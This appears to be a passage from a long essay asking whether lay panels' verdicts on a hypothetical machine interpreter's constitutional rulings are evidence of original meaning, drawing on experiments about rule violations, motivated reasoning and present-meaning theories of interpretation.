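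The next experiment kept the rules and their purposes the same but varied the person's character. In one story, a blind man brings a well-behaved guide dog into a restaurant that bans dogs. In one version he looks after the dog well, and in the other he has put it in an uncomfortable carrier after an operation. Across four such stories, making the person blameworthy raised the average rating from 2.60 to 4.37 when the person had breached only the letter of the rule. Participants may have called the cruel owner a rule-breaker because they had no other way to condemn him, so Flanagan and colleagues checked this with 213 new participants, who could say separately whether the conduct was wrong. The effect was smaller but remained, with ratings of 4.06 and 4.74.

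Blame and verdicts of violation also tend to go together, but this correlation is weaker evidence because finding a violation can also increase blame. *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports that people judged the same act more harshly after learning that it was illegal. In the experiment with the king, students gave their moral opinions after judging the violations, so their verdicts may have influenced those opinions. The guide-dog experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decided which owner each participant read about.

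Time to think also matters. In another experiment, 359 participants judged short cases either within four seconds or after waiting at least fifteen seconds. Those who waited could reread the case and had to explain their answers in writing, so the delay alone may not explain the difference between the groups. The shares in the table come from the researchers, and the likelihood ratios are calculated from those shares, assuming that a panellist endorses whichever ruling matches her own answer.

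| What the person breached | Time to answer | Share who saw a violation | Likelihood ratio if the letter decides | Likelihood ratio if the purpose decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter and purpose | 15 seconds or more | 96% | 24 | 24 |
| Letter and purpose | Up to 4 seconds | 94% | 16 | 16 |
| Letter only | 15 seconds or more | 67% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Letter only | Up to 4 seconds | 52% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
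| Purpose only | 15 seconds or more | 26% | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Purpose only | Up to 4 seconds | 43% | 1.3 | 0.8 |

When someone breaches both the letter and the purpose of a law, a lay verdict is strong evidence by either standard, but a country least needs a panel in such cases. When the letter and the purpose conflict, the verdict is much weaker evidence, and whoever interprets it must already know which of them decides the case. Reflection makes the verdict better evidence if the letter decides, but worse if the purpose does.

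Flanagan and colleagues favour the view that moral appraisal is a normal part of understanding a rule rather than an error. They suggest that jurors who acquit a guilty but justified defendant may regard the justification as part of what the law requires. Such jurors would then not be torn between the law and their sense of justice, though researchers often describe them that way.

Judges sometimes reason in a similar way. An Irish statute required applicants for citizenship to have lived there continuously for a year, and in 2019 the High Court took this to rule out even a day trip abroad. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading as "overly literal" and allowed up to six weeks of travel. Tobia and Slocum (2022), in *The Interpretation of Law*, studied 1,520 ordinary people and argue that some canons courts regard as expressing values also describe how ordinary readers understand legal texts.

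The experiments are best read as showing both a normal way of reading and an error. People who ask whether an action defeats a rule's good purpose are using the rule as most readers do, and they do so even when they have time to think. After the delay, 26 per cent still saw a violation when someone had defeated only the rule's purpose, compared with 6 per cent when he had breached neither its words nor its purpose. But an owner's cruelty to his dog is irrelevant to both the words and the purpose of a ban on dogs in restaurants, so a panellist who changes her verdict because of it has made a mistake, even if it is a common one.

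If panellists are always wrong to let moral judgment affect how they apply a rule, a country should give them plenty of time, let them record blame separately, and instruct them to follow the words. But if attention to purpose is part of ordinary understanding, these measures may suppress some of the evidence the panel was meant to provide, because the constitution's first readers presumably also considered a rule's purpose when they read it.

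Removing the measures would not recover the first readers' understanding. Flanagan's students gave weight to a purpose only when they approved of it, and people in 1791 approved of different things. A panel might reason as the first readers did and still reach a different verdict, because its members started from present-day values. This will hardly matter for a clause whose purpose almost everyone still admires, but it could decide a case where moral opinion has changed.

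The purposes of rules also become obscure with time. In another experiment, Flanagan and colleagues told 404 participants that a ban on shoes was meant either to keep the floors clean, which is easy to guess, or to reduce noise, which is harder. Participants judged this and similar rules on a four-point scale. When the purpose was hard to guess and the person in the story did not know it, breaches of the letter scored 3.34 and breaches of the purpose 2.57. When the purpose was easy to guess, the order reversed, with scores of 2.54 and 2.78. Whether the person knew the purpose made no detectable difference. If constitutions work the same way, readers today may take a clause more literally than its first readers did when its purpose has been forgotten. For example, few people today could explain why the Seventh Amendment has a twenty-dollar threshold.

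One argument for following the letter of a legal text does not depend on how ordinary readers apply it. Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin, whom Struchiner and colleagues quote, argue that even people with perfect motives would need definite rules, because they would still disagree about what is right. A charter binds people with very different values, so one may reasonably want its interpreters to keep to the words. But this argument is about how to govern, and it does not show that the charter's first readers took it literally.

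### Clauses that readers apply alike

The third of Struchiner's studies measured agreement on 24 cases that the researchers had designed to be difficult. Agreement was clearest on a speed limit of 60 kilometres an hour, where every participant who judged the violation rated it seven out of seven. However, 175 people shared 24 cases and three different questions, so only about ten of them can have answered this one. Other participants thought the driver had breached the text and also deserved blame, so the rule's wording and morality supported the same verdict. Even so, a number leaves little to argue about once everybody understands the unit, which was the difficulty with "twenty dollars".

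Rules written in everyday words can produce far less agreement than rules written in numbers. On a seven-point scale, the standard deviation, which measures how far answers spread around their average, peaks at about three, when half the participants choose one and half choose seven. It was 2.88 for a ban on littering and 2.81 for a ban on writing in library books. Since the word "writing" is easy to understand, the participants must have disagreed about whether the rule covered what the person had done. A charter in plain language can therefore still divide its readers when an unusual case comes up.

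For terms of art such as "bill of attainder", lay readers are more likely to agree on whom to ask than on an answer.

These experiments used rules about dogs, shoes, phones and speed, so it is harder to judge from them how readers apply broad moral terms. The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches", and nobody can apply that phrase without deciding what is reasonable. Following the letter then requires moral judgment, so telling panellists to keep to the words would not exclude it. The text also gives people with different values much less to agree on, which fits Fallon's doubts about contested provisions. Readers will presumably agree about extreme cases, such as a police officer who searches a house purely out of spite. In closer cases, a majority of 80 in 100 may partly reflect what people think of the police.

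## How far approval of the result drives lay verdicts

A panellist can understand a clause, know the facts of the case, and still call a ruling faithful mainly because she likes the result. Premise 4 rules this out, but sceptics who think a lay verdict records only acceptability suspect that it happens most of the time. The panellist need not be lying. In motivated reasoning, people fit their assessment of evidence and arguments to some goal other than accuracy, often without noticing. A panellist who resents the cost of civil juries might sincerely find the history of the silver dollar convincing when it leads the machine to refuse a jury, but far-fetched when it leads the machine to grant one.

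### Seven hundred people and three decisions

Simon and Scurich (2011), in *Lay Judgments of Judicial Decision Making*, showed 700 laypeople three judicial decisions and varied both the outcome and the judges' explanation. The judges gave no reasons, gave a single curt reason, gave reasons that all favoured the winner, or openly admitted that both sides had good arguments. The researchers described the legal procedure as sound in every case and told participants to judge how acceptable each decision was by the way the judges had made it, regardless of their own opinion of the outcome.

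Participants found the decisions highly acceptable when they agreed with the outcome and relatively unacceptable when they disagreed. This was true for all four kinds of explanation.

When participants agreed with the outcome, the judges' reasons made no difference to their ratings. Participants who disagreed did respond to the reasons. They rated decisions higher when the judges acknowledged good arguments on both sides than when all the reasons favoured one side, and they preferred no reasons at all to a single curt one. A panel that likes a ruling may therefore barely examine the machine's reasoning, and most of the scrutiny will come from members who dislike the result. Even those members may give more credit for candour than for accuracy, since an interpreter can acknowledge both sides and still reach the wrong conclusion.

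The experiment also replicated the coherence effect, in which people's views of separate arguments shift as they reach a decision until nearly all the arguments seem to support it. An undecided panellist may think the history of the dollar favours refusing a jury and the plain wording favours granting one. Once she has made up her mind, she may think both support her decision. If she then gives five reasons for her verdict, an official should not count them as five independent pieces of evidence.

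People mostly learn about court decisions from experts who comment on them in the media. Simon and Scurich (2013), in *The Effect of Legal Expert Commentary on Lay Judgments*, found that this commentary did not change how participants rated decisions, so it did not correct their bias. Participants considered the experts competent and their commentary reliable when the experts endorsed the participants' preferred outcome, and thought poorly of them otherwise. People seem to judge institutions in much the same way. In an experiment just before the 2010 American midterm elections, Fontana and Braman found that people rated an institution's competence according to whether they expected its decision to support their worldview.

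These findings weaken the case for giving a panel legal advisers. A panel that relied on one adviser who was right four times in five had a likelihood ratio of 4, but only if every member accepted his advice. Panellists who can see which side the advice helps may accept it only when they like the answer. An adviser who explains what "unusual" meant in 1791 before the panellists know which side it favours might get a fairer hearing, but the results do not show whether he would, because the commentators in the experiment endorsed particular outcomes.

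Simon and Scurich asked these participants about the acceptability of decisions and the legitimacy of the people who made them, not whether a ruling agreed with a text. A participant who honestly thinks the law favours the plaintiff has good reason to give a decision for the defendant a lower rating, because she thinks the judges made a mistake. Even if she followed the instruction to ignore the outcome, she could regard a legal mistake as a fault in how the judges reached it. The difference between the ratings of welcome and unwelcome decisions may therefore reflect both wishful thinking and honest disagreement about the law.

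### Changing what is at stake but not the law

Researchers can isolate wishful thinking by keeping the legal question the same and changing only how attractive each answer is. Furgeson, Babcock and Shane did this with law students in *Do a Law's Policy Implications Affect Beliefs About Its Constitutionality?* (2007). The students decided whether a hypothetical law was constitutional. They all saw the same legal evidence and had an incentive to choose the ruling it best supported, but the law raised taxes in some versions and cut them in others.

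Liberal students were more likely to strike down the law when it cut taxes than when it raised them, and conservative students did the opposite. Honest differences in reading the law cannot explain this pattern, because a student's general approach to constitutions should affect her answers to both versions of the law equally. Preferences also influenced the answers of students who believed they were unaffected. Asking panellists whether they kept their politics out of a verdict therefore reveals little.

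Law students are not laypeople, but this experiment comes closer to a panel's task than a question about acceptability does. Constitutionality is still not quite the same as fidelity to original meaning. A student could think a law is constitutional because of precedent, for example, without any view about how readers understood the text at adoption.

Preferences can also affect a verdict before anyone considers the text, by changing what people think happened. In *They Saw a Protest* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2012), participants watched a video of a demonstration. Half believed it was a protest against abortion outside a clinic. The other half believed it was a protest outside a campus recruitment centre against the American military's "don't ask, don't tell" policy on gay service members. According to a post on the legal blog Volokh Conspiracy, participants had to say whether the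 demonstrators had broken a law against intentionally obstructing, intimidating or threatening people entering or leaving a building.

The researchers classified participants by two sets of values. Hierarchical people want authority to follow clear social roles, while egalitarians object to such rankings. Individualists think people should look after themselves without interference from the group, while communitarians think everyone's wellbeing is a shared responsibility. All participants watched the same video of a protest. Among hierarchical individualists, 83 per cent saw the demonstrators block people when the protest was described as being at a recruitment centre, but only 62 per cent did when it was described as being at a clinic. Among egalitarian communitarians, the shares were 35 and 56 per cent respectively. Changing the description therefore shifted the two groups by 21 percentage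 points each, in opposite directions.

A panel could agree completely on what a charter's guarantee of free speech means and still divide like this over a ruling on a protest. An agreed statement of facts would remove much of the problem if panellists accepted it, but their preferences would still affect how they read the charter's words.

### Water in the desert

In a later experiment, reported in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues told 1,554 people, including 253 sitting judges, to rule as judges on two problems of statutory interpretation. The parties admitted what they had done, and only the meaning of the law was in dispute.

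One problem concerned a law against leaving "garbage, refuse, junk, or other debris" in a national wildlife preserve. The defendants left 400 reusable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border, and participants had to decide whether the containers were junk or debris. In one version, the defendants were aid workers who left the water for people crossing the border illegally. In the other, they were construction workers building a border fence who meant to drink the water themselves. Kahan and colleagues, who were lawyers and a judge, considered this difference irrelevant to the legal question.

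The table gives the share of the general public who found a violation.

| Outlook | Aid workers left the water | Construction workers left the water |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 77% | 41% |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 52% | 74% |

The containers were the same in both versions. Readers can reasonably disagree about whether a refillable container is debris, but the answer cannot reasonably depend on who was going to drink the water.

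The other problem concerned a police officer who had disclosed confidential information. A statute made it a crime to "knowingly violate" a ban on such disclosures. The officer said he had not known of the ban, and participants had to decide whether his ignorance was a defence. In one version, he had warned a centre that counselled women against abortion that a job applicant belonged to a pro-choice group. Sixty per cent of egalitarian individualists found a violation, compared with 39 per cent of hierarchical communitarians. When he had instead warned a centre that gave information about abortion services that an applicant belonged to an anti-abortion group, 52 per cent of the first group and 53 per cent of the second found a violation.

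Kahan and colleagues combined the two problems to estimate how much more likely people were to find a violation when that answer fit their outlook than when it conflicted with it. The estimates come from statistical models, so they differ slightly from the raw percentages.

| Group | Participants | Average effect, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 800 | 22 | 16 to 28 |
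| Law students | 284 | 12 | −2 to 26 |
| Lawyers | 217 | 2 | −12 to 16 |
| Judges | 253 | −5 | −17 to 7 |

The estimate for the public is fairly precise and well above zero. For judges, the results were about 20 times more probable if outlook had no effect than if it had an effect of 10 points. But they were only 2.7 times more probable if outlook had no effect than if it had an effect of 5 points, so judges may still have a small bias. The students' results are the least clear, because they best fit an effect about half as large as the public's but are also compatible with no effect or with one as large as the public's.

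The judges and lawyers had strong political views too. Their opinions about the risks of climate change and of legalising marijuana divided along the same lines as the public's. Kahan and colleagues therefore think that legal training protects people from this bias only when they are doing legal work. They call the trained ability to notice the legally relevant features of a case "situation sense", a term borrowed from Llewellyn, the critic of the canons. Laypeople may lack this ability however clever they are. Kahan and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people who were better at careful reasoning divided more sharply over politically charged facts.

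Most lawyers and judges thought that the water containers were not debris, whoever had left them. If they were right, a ruling of "no violation" would be faithful. In the version with the aid workers, 35 per cent of the public agreed with them and 65 per cent gave the opposite answer. If each panellist endorses whichever ruling matches her own answer, the likelihood ratio of an endorsement is 35 to 65, or about 0.5, so an endorsement would be evidence against fidelity. In the version with the construction workers, the public was almost evenly divided, so the ratio is close to 1.

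This calculation may favour the lawyers, since "junk" and "debris" are everyday words and, on Solum's account, ordinary readers have as good a claim as lawyers to know what they mean. If the containers were debris in the ordinary sense, the ratio in the aid workers' case would be 65 to 35, or about 1.9. But the same sense has to apply to the construction workers' case, where the public's answers give a ratio of about 1. Whichever reading is correct, the public's verdict was weak or misleading evidence in at least one version.

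Kahan and colleagues tested only two problems, both about statutes, and the judges were volunteers from state courts. The researchers also chose ambiguous laws and parties likely to provoke strong feelings. The public would probably have shown less bias in a dispute between two neighbours over a boundary fence. However, panels would presumably review a charter's most contested rulings, which are also likely to combine ambiguous words with strong feelings.

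Kahan and colleagues suggest that laypeople can usually recognise a valid legal decision even if they could not have worked it out themselves, much as patients can recognise a competent doctor. They expect this ability to fail when a decision becomes a matter of group loyalty. If so, lay verdicts are least reliable on these decisions, which are also the ones a suspicious country would most want checked by outsiders.

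### When values are part of the law

Panellists with different values may reach different verdicts without being biased. Kahan and colleagues distinguish values internal to the law from values external to it. American competition law, for example, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade", and judges cannot apply the phrase without some theory of what competition is for. A judge who relies on such a theory is doing what the law requires, unlike one who decides the case by asking which political party will gain votes from the result.

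Kahan and colleagues use this distinction to explain the results of an earlier experiment by Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci. Judges and law students considered research on whether the death penalty deters crime. In both groups, political outlook was related to whether people treated the research as decisive on whether the death penalty was constitutional. Outlook also affected whether students, but not judges, thought a court should admit the research as evidence. Kahan and colleagues argue that the constitutional question calls for moral judgment, so a connection with political outlook does not prove bias there.

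When a charter clause uses a broad moral term, a correlation between politics and verdicts cannot show whether people are biased. People who distrust the police may be more likely to call a search "unreasonable" because they value privacy more, which is relevant to what is reasonable. A better test varies a detail that everyone agrees is irrelevant, such as whether the police searched the home of a socialist or a nationalist. A panellist who applies a consistent standard of privacy will give the same answer in both cases.

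A panellist who passes this test may still not satisfy an originalist, because her standard of privacy may be consistent but differ from the one readers in 1791 would have applied.

### Evidence that preference is not everything

Laypeople care how a judge reads a constitution, and not only as a clue to how the judge will rule, according to work by Christopher Krewson and Ryan Owens that Brown and Krewson (2024) summarise in *Constitutional Recency and Support for Judicial Review*. Whether a judge is an originalist or a living constitutionalist explains more of the variation in Americans' support for judges than the judge's religion, age, race, sex or personality, and only the judge's ideology clearly explains more. Judicial philosophy also affects how people evaluate court decisions, even after researchers account for partisanship and other influences.

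Democrats and Republicans tend to favour different constitutional philosophies, but many people depart from their party's usual view. Brown and Krewson surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,978 adults and found that 57 per cent of Democrats favoured a living interpretation of the United States Constitution and 16 per cent an originalist one. Among Republicans, 48 per cent favoured originalism and 25 per cent a living interpretation. If people chose a philosophy only to show party loyalty, it would be odd for a quarter of Republicans to hold the view usually associated with Democrats.

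In the same survey, Brown and Krewson described a state court that had struck down a law and asked whether it was appropriate for a court to do so. As they had predicted in hypotheses published in advance, people were more supportive of striking down a law they opposed, which agrees with the older experiments on preference. But the age of the constitutional provision also affected their answers, even when the court had struck down a law they supported.

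These findings suggest that lay judgments depend on more than approval of the result, but they are weaker evidence that laypeople can recognise fidelity. Someone may prefer originalist judges without being able to tell whether a particular ruling fits the original meaning. PsyPost's *Most Americans don't actually understand the judicial philosophies they endorse* describes research co-written by the political scientist Miles Armaly that casts doubt on whether people know what their preferred philosophy involves. In an earlier survey, however, Jamal Greene, Nathaniel Persily and Stephen Ansolabehere found that people who wanted judges to follow the law strictly, whatever the public wanted, were more likely to call themselves originalists. People may grasp the general idea of originalism but not know enough to check a ruling.

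A court's decision can change what people believe the constitution requires. *The Costs of Policy Legitimation* (Fontana and Krewson, 2022) found that learning that the Supreme Court had upheld an affirmative action policy increased public support for both its constitutionality and its desirability. Fontana and Krewson nonetheless judged the Court's power to confer legitimacy to be weak. Earlier, Fontana and Braman found that a Supreme Court decision made people's views on the underlying constitutional question more extreme. A panel that hears the machine's ruling before it votes may therefore move towards the ruling or react against it instead of reading the text afresh.

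### Liking a result because of the text

If a survey finds that nearly everyone who likes a ruling also calls it faithful, approval may have produced the verdicts, or people may like the ruling because they think it is faithful. For example, a panellist who believes that the charter guarantees a jury, and that governments should keep their promises, may be pleased with a ruling that grants a jury because she thinks it is faithful. She would have wanted a different result if she had read the text differently.

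Approval and verdict may also share a cause. Someone who grew up among gun owners may have learned both to value guns and to read the Second Amendment as protecting them, without either causing the other. Or the ruling may have influenced both, as the Supreme Court's decision did in Fontana and Krewson's experiment. Any of these can produce the same survey results.

Random assignment better separates approval of the result from reading of the text. A researcher could tell half the participants that the plaintiff with the $25 claim is a tenant suing a landlord, and the other half that the landlord is suing the tenant. The text and the sum stay the same, so differences in how people read "twenty dollars" should average out between the groups. If people who sympathise with tenants favour a jury only when the tenant asks for one, their sympathy has affected their verdict.

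The researcher must change nothing that matters legally. Kahan and colleagues criticise an experiment by Andrew Wistrich, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie on this ground. More judges accepted a medical claim to use marijuana from a married accountant than from an unemployed man on probation for assault, and the researchers took this as evidence that emotion influences judges. But the accountant had severe pain from bone cancer, while the other man had occasional mild seizures. The statute required a "serious or debilitating" condition, so even judges who ignored their sympathies could have treated the two men differently.

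An experiment that changes only who benefits from a ruling can show that preference affects verdicts, but not whether the text does too. To test both, the researcher must also vary whether the ruling fits the text, which requires a text whose correct reading she already knows. She could write a short charter for an imaginary country, with a glossary that fixes the meaning of each important word. Each participant would then review one of four rulings, either faithful or unfaithful to the charter, with a result the participant likes or dislikes. She would also have to choose results that participants would like or dislike regardless of how they read the charter.

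The table shows what two theories predict for such an experiment. In the mixed-motives column, 22 of every 100 participants vote for the result they like, which matches the average effect on the public in Kahan's experiment. The other 78 go by the text, and four in five of them read it correctly. The four-in-five figure is invented.

| Ruling | Endorsements if only approval matters | Endorsements with mixed motives |
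|---|---|---|
| Faithful, result liked | 100 | 84 |
| Unfaithful, result liked | 100 | 38 |
| Faithful, result disliked | 0 | 62 |
| Unfaithful, result disliked | 0 | 16 |

If lay verdicts depend only on approval of the result, changing the text has no effect on them and they are worthless as evidence. If people have mixed motives, a faithful ruling gets 46 more endorsements than an unfaithful one, whether or not they like the result. Experiments on ordinary rules already make the approval-only theory hard to believe. Flanagan's participants were much more likely to see a violation when someone had breached only the letter of a rule than when he had breached nothing, although the rules covered subjects such as shoes and speed limits, about which few people have strong political feelings.

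Approval of the result distorts verdicts more when the text is hard to interpret. Suppose that everyone on the panel likes the result, that 22 in 100 still vote for whatever they like, and that only 60 per cent of the others interpret the text correctly. Then 69 in 100 would endorse a faithful ruling and 53 in 100 an unfaithful one. A large enough panel would usually endorse the ruling whether or not it was faithful. Adding members who share this preference would make a majority more likely without making it better evidence.

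The assumptions behind the table also imply that a vote is stronger evidence when it goes against the panellist's own preference. An endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 84 to 38, or about 2.2, when panellists like the result, and 62 to 16, or about 4, when they dislike it, because nobody who votes by preference endorses an unwelcome ruling. Likewise, a vote that a ruling is unfaithful is stronger evidence from a panellist who likes the result than from one who wanted the other side to win. To use this difference, an official would have to know what each panellist wanted before she heard the ruling, and allow for panellists so anxious to seem impartial that they vote against whatever they like.

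## Present meaning and present consent as the standard

So far, a panellist who takes "twenty dollars" to mean twenty modern dollars has counted as mistaken, because the word meant silver coins in 1791. Some legal scholars would say that she has read the clause correctly, because they hold that a charter binds people by what its words mean now. Other critics of originalism care less about which period's meaning applies than about whether living people can accept the charter's rule, so they have reason to value a panel as a measure of acceptability. Both positions give weight to present readers, but they would use a panel differently.

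Suppose a popular president is nearing the end of her second term. The Twenty-Second Amendment bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, so the machine rules that she cannot stand again. Panellists asked what the words mean now will call the ruling faithful, even if they would all vote for her, but they may reject it if asked whether they can accept it.

### Reading the text in today's language

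Originalists are textualists who also look to the past for a text's meaning. Schauer (2022), in *Unoriginal Textualism*, argues that people can accept a text's authority without using its original meaning. Judges already do this with some statutes. In 2010, for example, the Supreme Court used dictionaries from 1989 and 2009 to confirm the ordinary meaning of a word that Congress enacted in 1947.

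Words can have a meaning that no author intended. Schauer asks us to imagine that shells wash up on a beach in the pattern C-A-T. Nobody intended anything, but English readers will think of cats because the conventions of their language give those letters that meaning. Originalists who look for public meaning already rely on such conventions instead of the framers' private intentions. If conventions gave the text a public meaning in 1791, today's conventions give it one too.

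Conventional meaning can leave out part of a message. Someone who answers an offer of dessert with "I'm on a diet" has refused it, although none of her words means "no". A historian might find similar implications in the Sixth Amendment, which gives defendants the right to be "confronted with the witnesses" against them. Schauer accepts that a reading without these historical implications may be incomplete, but he thinks it is often sufficient to answer the question being asked.

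Schauer argues mainly that a constitution should guide the people who have to obey it. The Supreme Court decided only 59 cases with full opinions after oral argument in its 2019 term, while police officers, prosecutors, city councillors and teachers have to follow the Constitution all the time. A prosecutor who wants to use an absent witness's statement can't stop to research what "confronted" meant in 1791. Schauer wants officials to be able to obey the Constitution as drivers obey a stop sign, without waiting for a court to interpret it. He concedes that this may be a fantasy for many of its most important provisions, which are too vague to guide anyone directly.

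Foley, in *An actual alternative to originalism*, published on SCOTUSblog in April 2026, also defends present public meaning, but argues from a theory of what makes something law. Justice Barrett holds that ratification fixed the Constitution's meaning because it was the democratic act that made the text law. Foley traces her view to the nineteenth-century philosopher John Austin, who thought of law as a sovereign's command. Foley prefers H. L. A. Hart's theory that a legal system depends on a "rule of recognition", a basic rule that a society continues to accept and that gives its other rules their authority. He points out that the ratifying conventions had no authority under the previous law, the Articles of Confederation, to make the Constitution binding. He thinks the Constitution is law today because Americans still accept it, and that judges should therefore read it as Americans now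 understand it.

That conclusion doesn't quite follow. People might accept the Constitution and also expect judges to apply its original meaning, as many respondents told Brown and Krewson they did. Continued acceptance can explain why the text is law without showing whether its original or present meaning counts.

Solum, who thinks adoption fixed the meaning, says that reading an old letter as if someone had written it today would look like a strategy for deliberate misunderstanding. This is a strong objection if the reader wants to know what the writer was communicating, but Schauer's prosecutor wants to know what she may do this afternoon. Still, Schauer's argument from guidance does not solve the problem that, when the meaning of a charter's words changes, the law can change without anyone deciding that it should. The change from silver to paper dollars reduced the jury threshold from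 about $709 to $20 in today's money, though nobody voted to give more people juries.

### What panellists can witness

Neither Schauer nor Foley proposes lay panels, but their standard would make a panel's evidence more direct. The argument would not need premise 3, that present readers can recover the original meaning, because the readings of panellists who speak the language are themselves examples of how people now understand plain words.

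This changes the result for the invented panel that considered the $25 claim. Sixty of its 100 members objected to the cost of juries and the other 40 took "dollars" in its modern sense, so on the silver reading the panel's endorsement of a refusal was no evidence of fidelity. If the modern sense is correct, refusing a jury is faithful when the claim is for $15 and unfaithful when it is for $25. All 100 panellists would endorse the refusal at $15, but only the 60 who object to the cost would endorse it at $25, so the likelihood ratio is 100 to 60, or about 1.7. The ratio would be much higher if nobody voted on cost, so premise 4 still matters. Premise 5 matters too, because an endorsement from panellists who merely repeat the machine's explanation is poor evidence of anything else.

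Under a present-meaning standard, changes in the meanings of words would also no longer weaken the evidence as the charter aged. In the earlier calculation, unnoticed changes reduced a likelihood ratio from 4 to 1.3 over ten centuries. Here the ratio would stay at 4, because a word's new sense would be the correct one.

Laypeople do not know the meaning of every word firsthand. Schauer explains that a "public" can be a smaller community of speakers, such as New Englanders, who call a long sandwich a "grinder". Today's lawyers are the best source for the present meaning of a legal term such as "bill of attainder". Schauer also asks how the people a text is expected to address would understand it, and many of them are officials. A country that adopted his reasoning might therefore want police officers and town councillors on the panel.

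Moral terms are harder, because it is unclear when a change in people's values becomes a change in meaning. Schauer thinks "cruel" means the same as it did in 1791, although people now apply it with different moral views. Foley believes the public meaning of "equal protection" has become much broader, since in 1868 the phrase clearly did not require any equality in voting rights. Suppose a panel says that a law giving some citizens less voting power violates equal protection. Foley could treat its answer as evidence of what the text means. Schauer would probably have to say the panellists were reporting their values on a question the words left open.

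Foley's approach comes closer to measuring acceptability, because people's understanding of equality tends to change with what they are willing to tolerate. He tries to keep meaning and acceptability apart by insisting that judges follow the text rather than a moral purpose they find in it. When the public's understanding is unclear, he wants courts to uphold what the legislature has done. Under the same rule, a panel whose members agree that an outcome is unfair but disagree about what the clause means would give the machine no reason to strike down a law.

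Bell (2013), in *The Constitution as if Consent Mattered*, wants interpreters to seek the Constitution's "plain, present, public meaning" because this would maximise the consent of the people it now governs. As Schauer explains Bell's reasoning, people have to understand what they are consenting to. Bell relies on ordinary speakers of English, who he says can take context into account. In a post that Volokh quotes, he points out that they can tell when "it" means the House of Representatives and when it means the writ of habeas corpus.

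But a person can understand a rule without consenting to it. A panellist may know exactly what the two-term limit means and still refuse to accept that dead politicians can stop her from electing the president she wants. Schauer keeps his argument separate from Bell's. He wants the text to constrain officials, and he takes no position on whether this makes citizens freer.

### The dead hand and the power to amend

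The panellist's complaint is the dead-hand objection. Strauss (2003), in *Common Law, Common Ground, and Jefferson's Principle*, asks why people today should let the framers' provisions rule them. Even if the framers were unusually wise, he argues, that would not be reason enough, since we would not agree to be ruled by unusually wise people in another country. Thomas Jefferson made a similar complaint when he wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living.

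Madison replied that the dead had also made improvements, including the Constitution, and that the living owed a debt for the benefits. Wurman's *A Debt Against the Living* develops this argument into a defence of originalism. The argument gives people a reason not to discard a useful inheritance casually, but it is less persuasive about a provision that now does more harm than good. A debt to the founders also does not obviously require us to read their words in the old sense, since Schauer could honour it by obeying the same text in modern English.

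Foley objects on democratic grounds, arguing that later generations live under "the rule of ancestors" if they must follow an earlier generation's understanding. He adds that much of the text still in force dates from before the groups excluded from the founding electorate could vote.

Originalists answer that a public that no longer accepts a provision should amend it. Judges who update the text themselves take that decision away from voters, whereas an amendment makes the change openly and gives the new rule its own democratic authority. On this account, living citizens are free to reject provisions that earlier generations adopted, and if they leave a provision alone, they have in some sense accepted it.

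The argument works fairly well for many American state constitutions. Brown and Krewson report that the median state constitution receives more amendments in 20 years than the federal Constitution has received in 200. Most states have replaced their constitution at least once, and Louisiana is on its eleventh. When a legislature could easily propose a change and doesn't, its inaction is some evidence that it endorses the existing provision.

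People's failure to amend a provision is weaker evidence that they consent to it when amendment is difficult. If a simple majority can amend a charter, a provision that most people reject is unlikely to last. If three-quarters must agree, a provision that 70% of people want to remove will survive. If nobody can amend the text, a provision survives whether people support it or not, so its survival is no evidence of consent.

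The federal Constitution is relatively hard to amend, with only 15 amendments in the past 200 years. Some critics blame originalism for the breakdown in the amendment process. The Independence Institute's *Answering the Latest Anti-Originalism Narrative* calls this charge particularly far from the truth and describes originalism as a new name for a method English lawyers were using by the sixteenth century. Even if that history is right and originalists did not cause the problem, the advice to amend does not help a citizen who cannot get an amendment passed.

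If the charter that the machine interprets cannot change, telling people to amend it does not answer the dead-hand objection. People who reject a provision can put up with it, press for a different interpretation, or replace the whole charter outside its own rules. Americans have replaced a charter this way before, if Foley is right that the ratifying conventions lacked authority under the Articles of Confederation.

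Reading the Constitution by its present meaning would do little to answer the objection that the dead govern the living. That objection is about who chose the rules, and understanding a rule better does not give the living a choice about it. Each state would still have two senators, for example, because the meaning of "two" has not changed, even if a large state thinks this is unfair. If Schauer is right that nearly all of the Constitution means the same now as it did at adoption, his method leaves almost as much power with the dead as originalism does.

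### Acceptance of an ageing charter

A panel that measures acceptability could at least give living people a regular way to say that they no longer accept a rule. Their acceptance matters in practice because courts cannot enforce their own rulings, as Brown and Krewson note, and so depend on officials and the public to comply. A machine interpreter presumably would too. If panels began to reject one kind of ruling, the government would have some warning before people started to ignore such rulings.

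People can find a result acceptable in this sense without approving of it. The losing side in a lawsuit may dislike the result but still accept it because it thinks the procedure was fair or the rule is worth keeping. A panel should therefore be able to distinguish "I would have preferred another result" from "I cannot accept being bound by this".

But acceptability would be a dangerous test of whether a ruling should stand. Schauer emphasises that constitutions sometimes stop well-meaning officials from doing things that would be good in the short run. The First Amendment protected Clarence Brandenburg, who told his fellow Ku Klux Klan members that "revengeance" against Black and Jewish people might be necessary. Rules on searches and confessions sometimes free people who are plainly guilty. Many panels would dislike such rulings, and if panels could overturn rulings they disliked, constitutional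 rights would be weakest for the people the public most wanted to silence or punish. A country can therefore have good reason to measure acceptability without giving the panel a veto.

Brown and Krewson's experiment with 1,978 American adults suggests how much a constitution's age can affect the measurement. Participants first rated their support for seven policies on a scale from one to six. They then judged whether it was appropriate for a state court to strike down a law containing one of those policies. The researchers randomly varied whether the state had ratified the relevant constitutional provision in 1896 or 2016.

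People gave the court more support when it relied on the 2016 provision, even if they favoured the law it had struck down. Replacing the new provision with the old one reduced support by as much as moving a participant 1.26 points towards favouring the law on the six-point policy scale, about a quarter of the distance from strong opposition to strong support. Whether the law had passed the legislature easily or narrowly made no detectable difference.

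A machine interpreter could read a provision equally well 20 and 120 years after its adoption, and people might still be less willing to accept the later ruling simply because the provision was older. A fall in support would then be a reason to consider the charter's age before blaming the interpreter.

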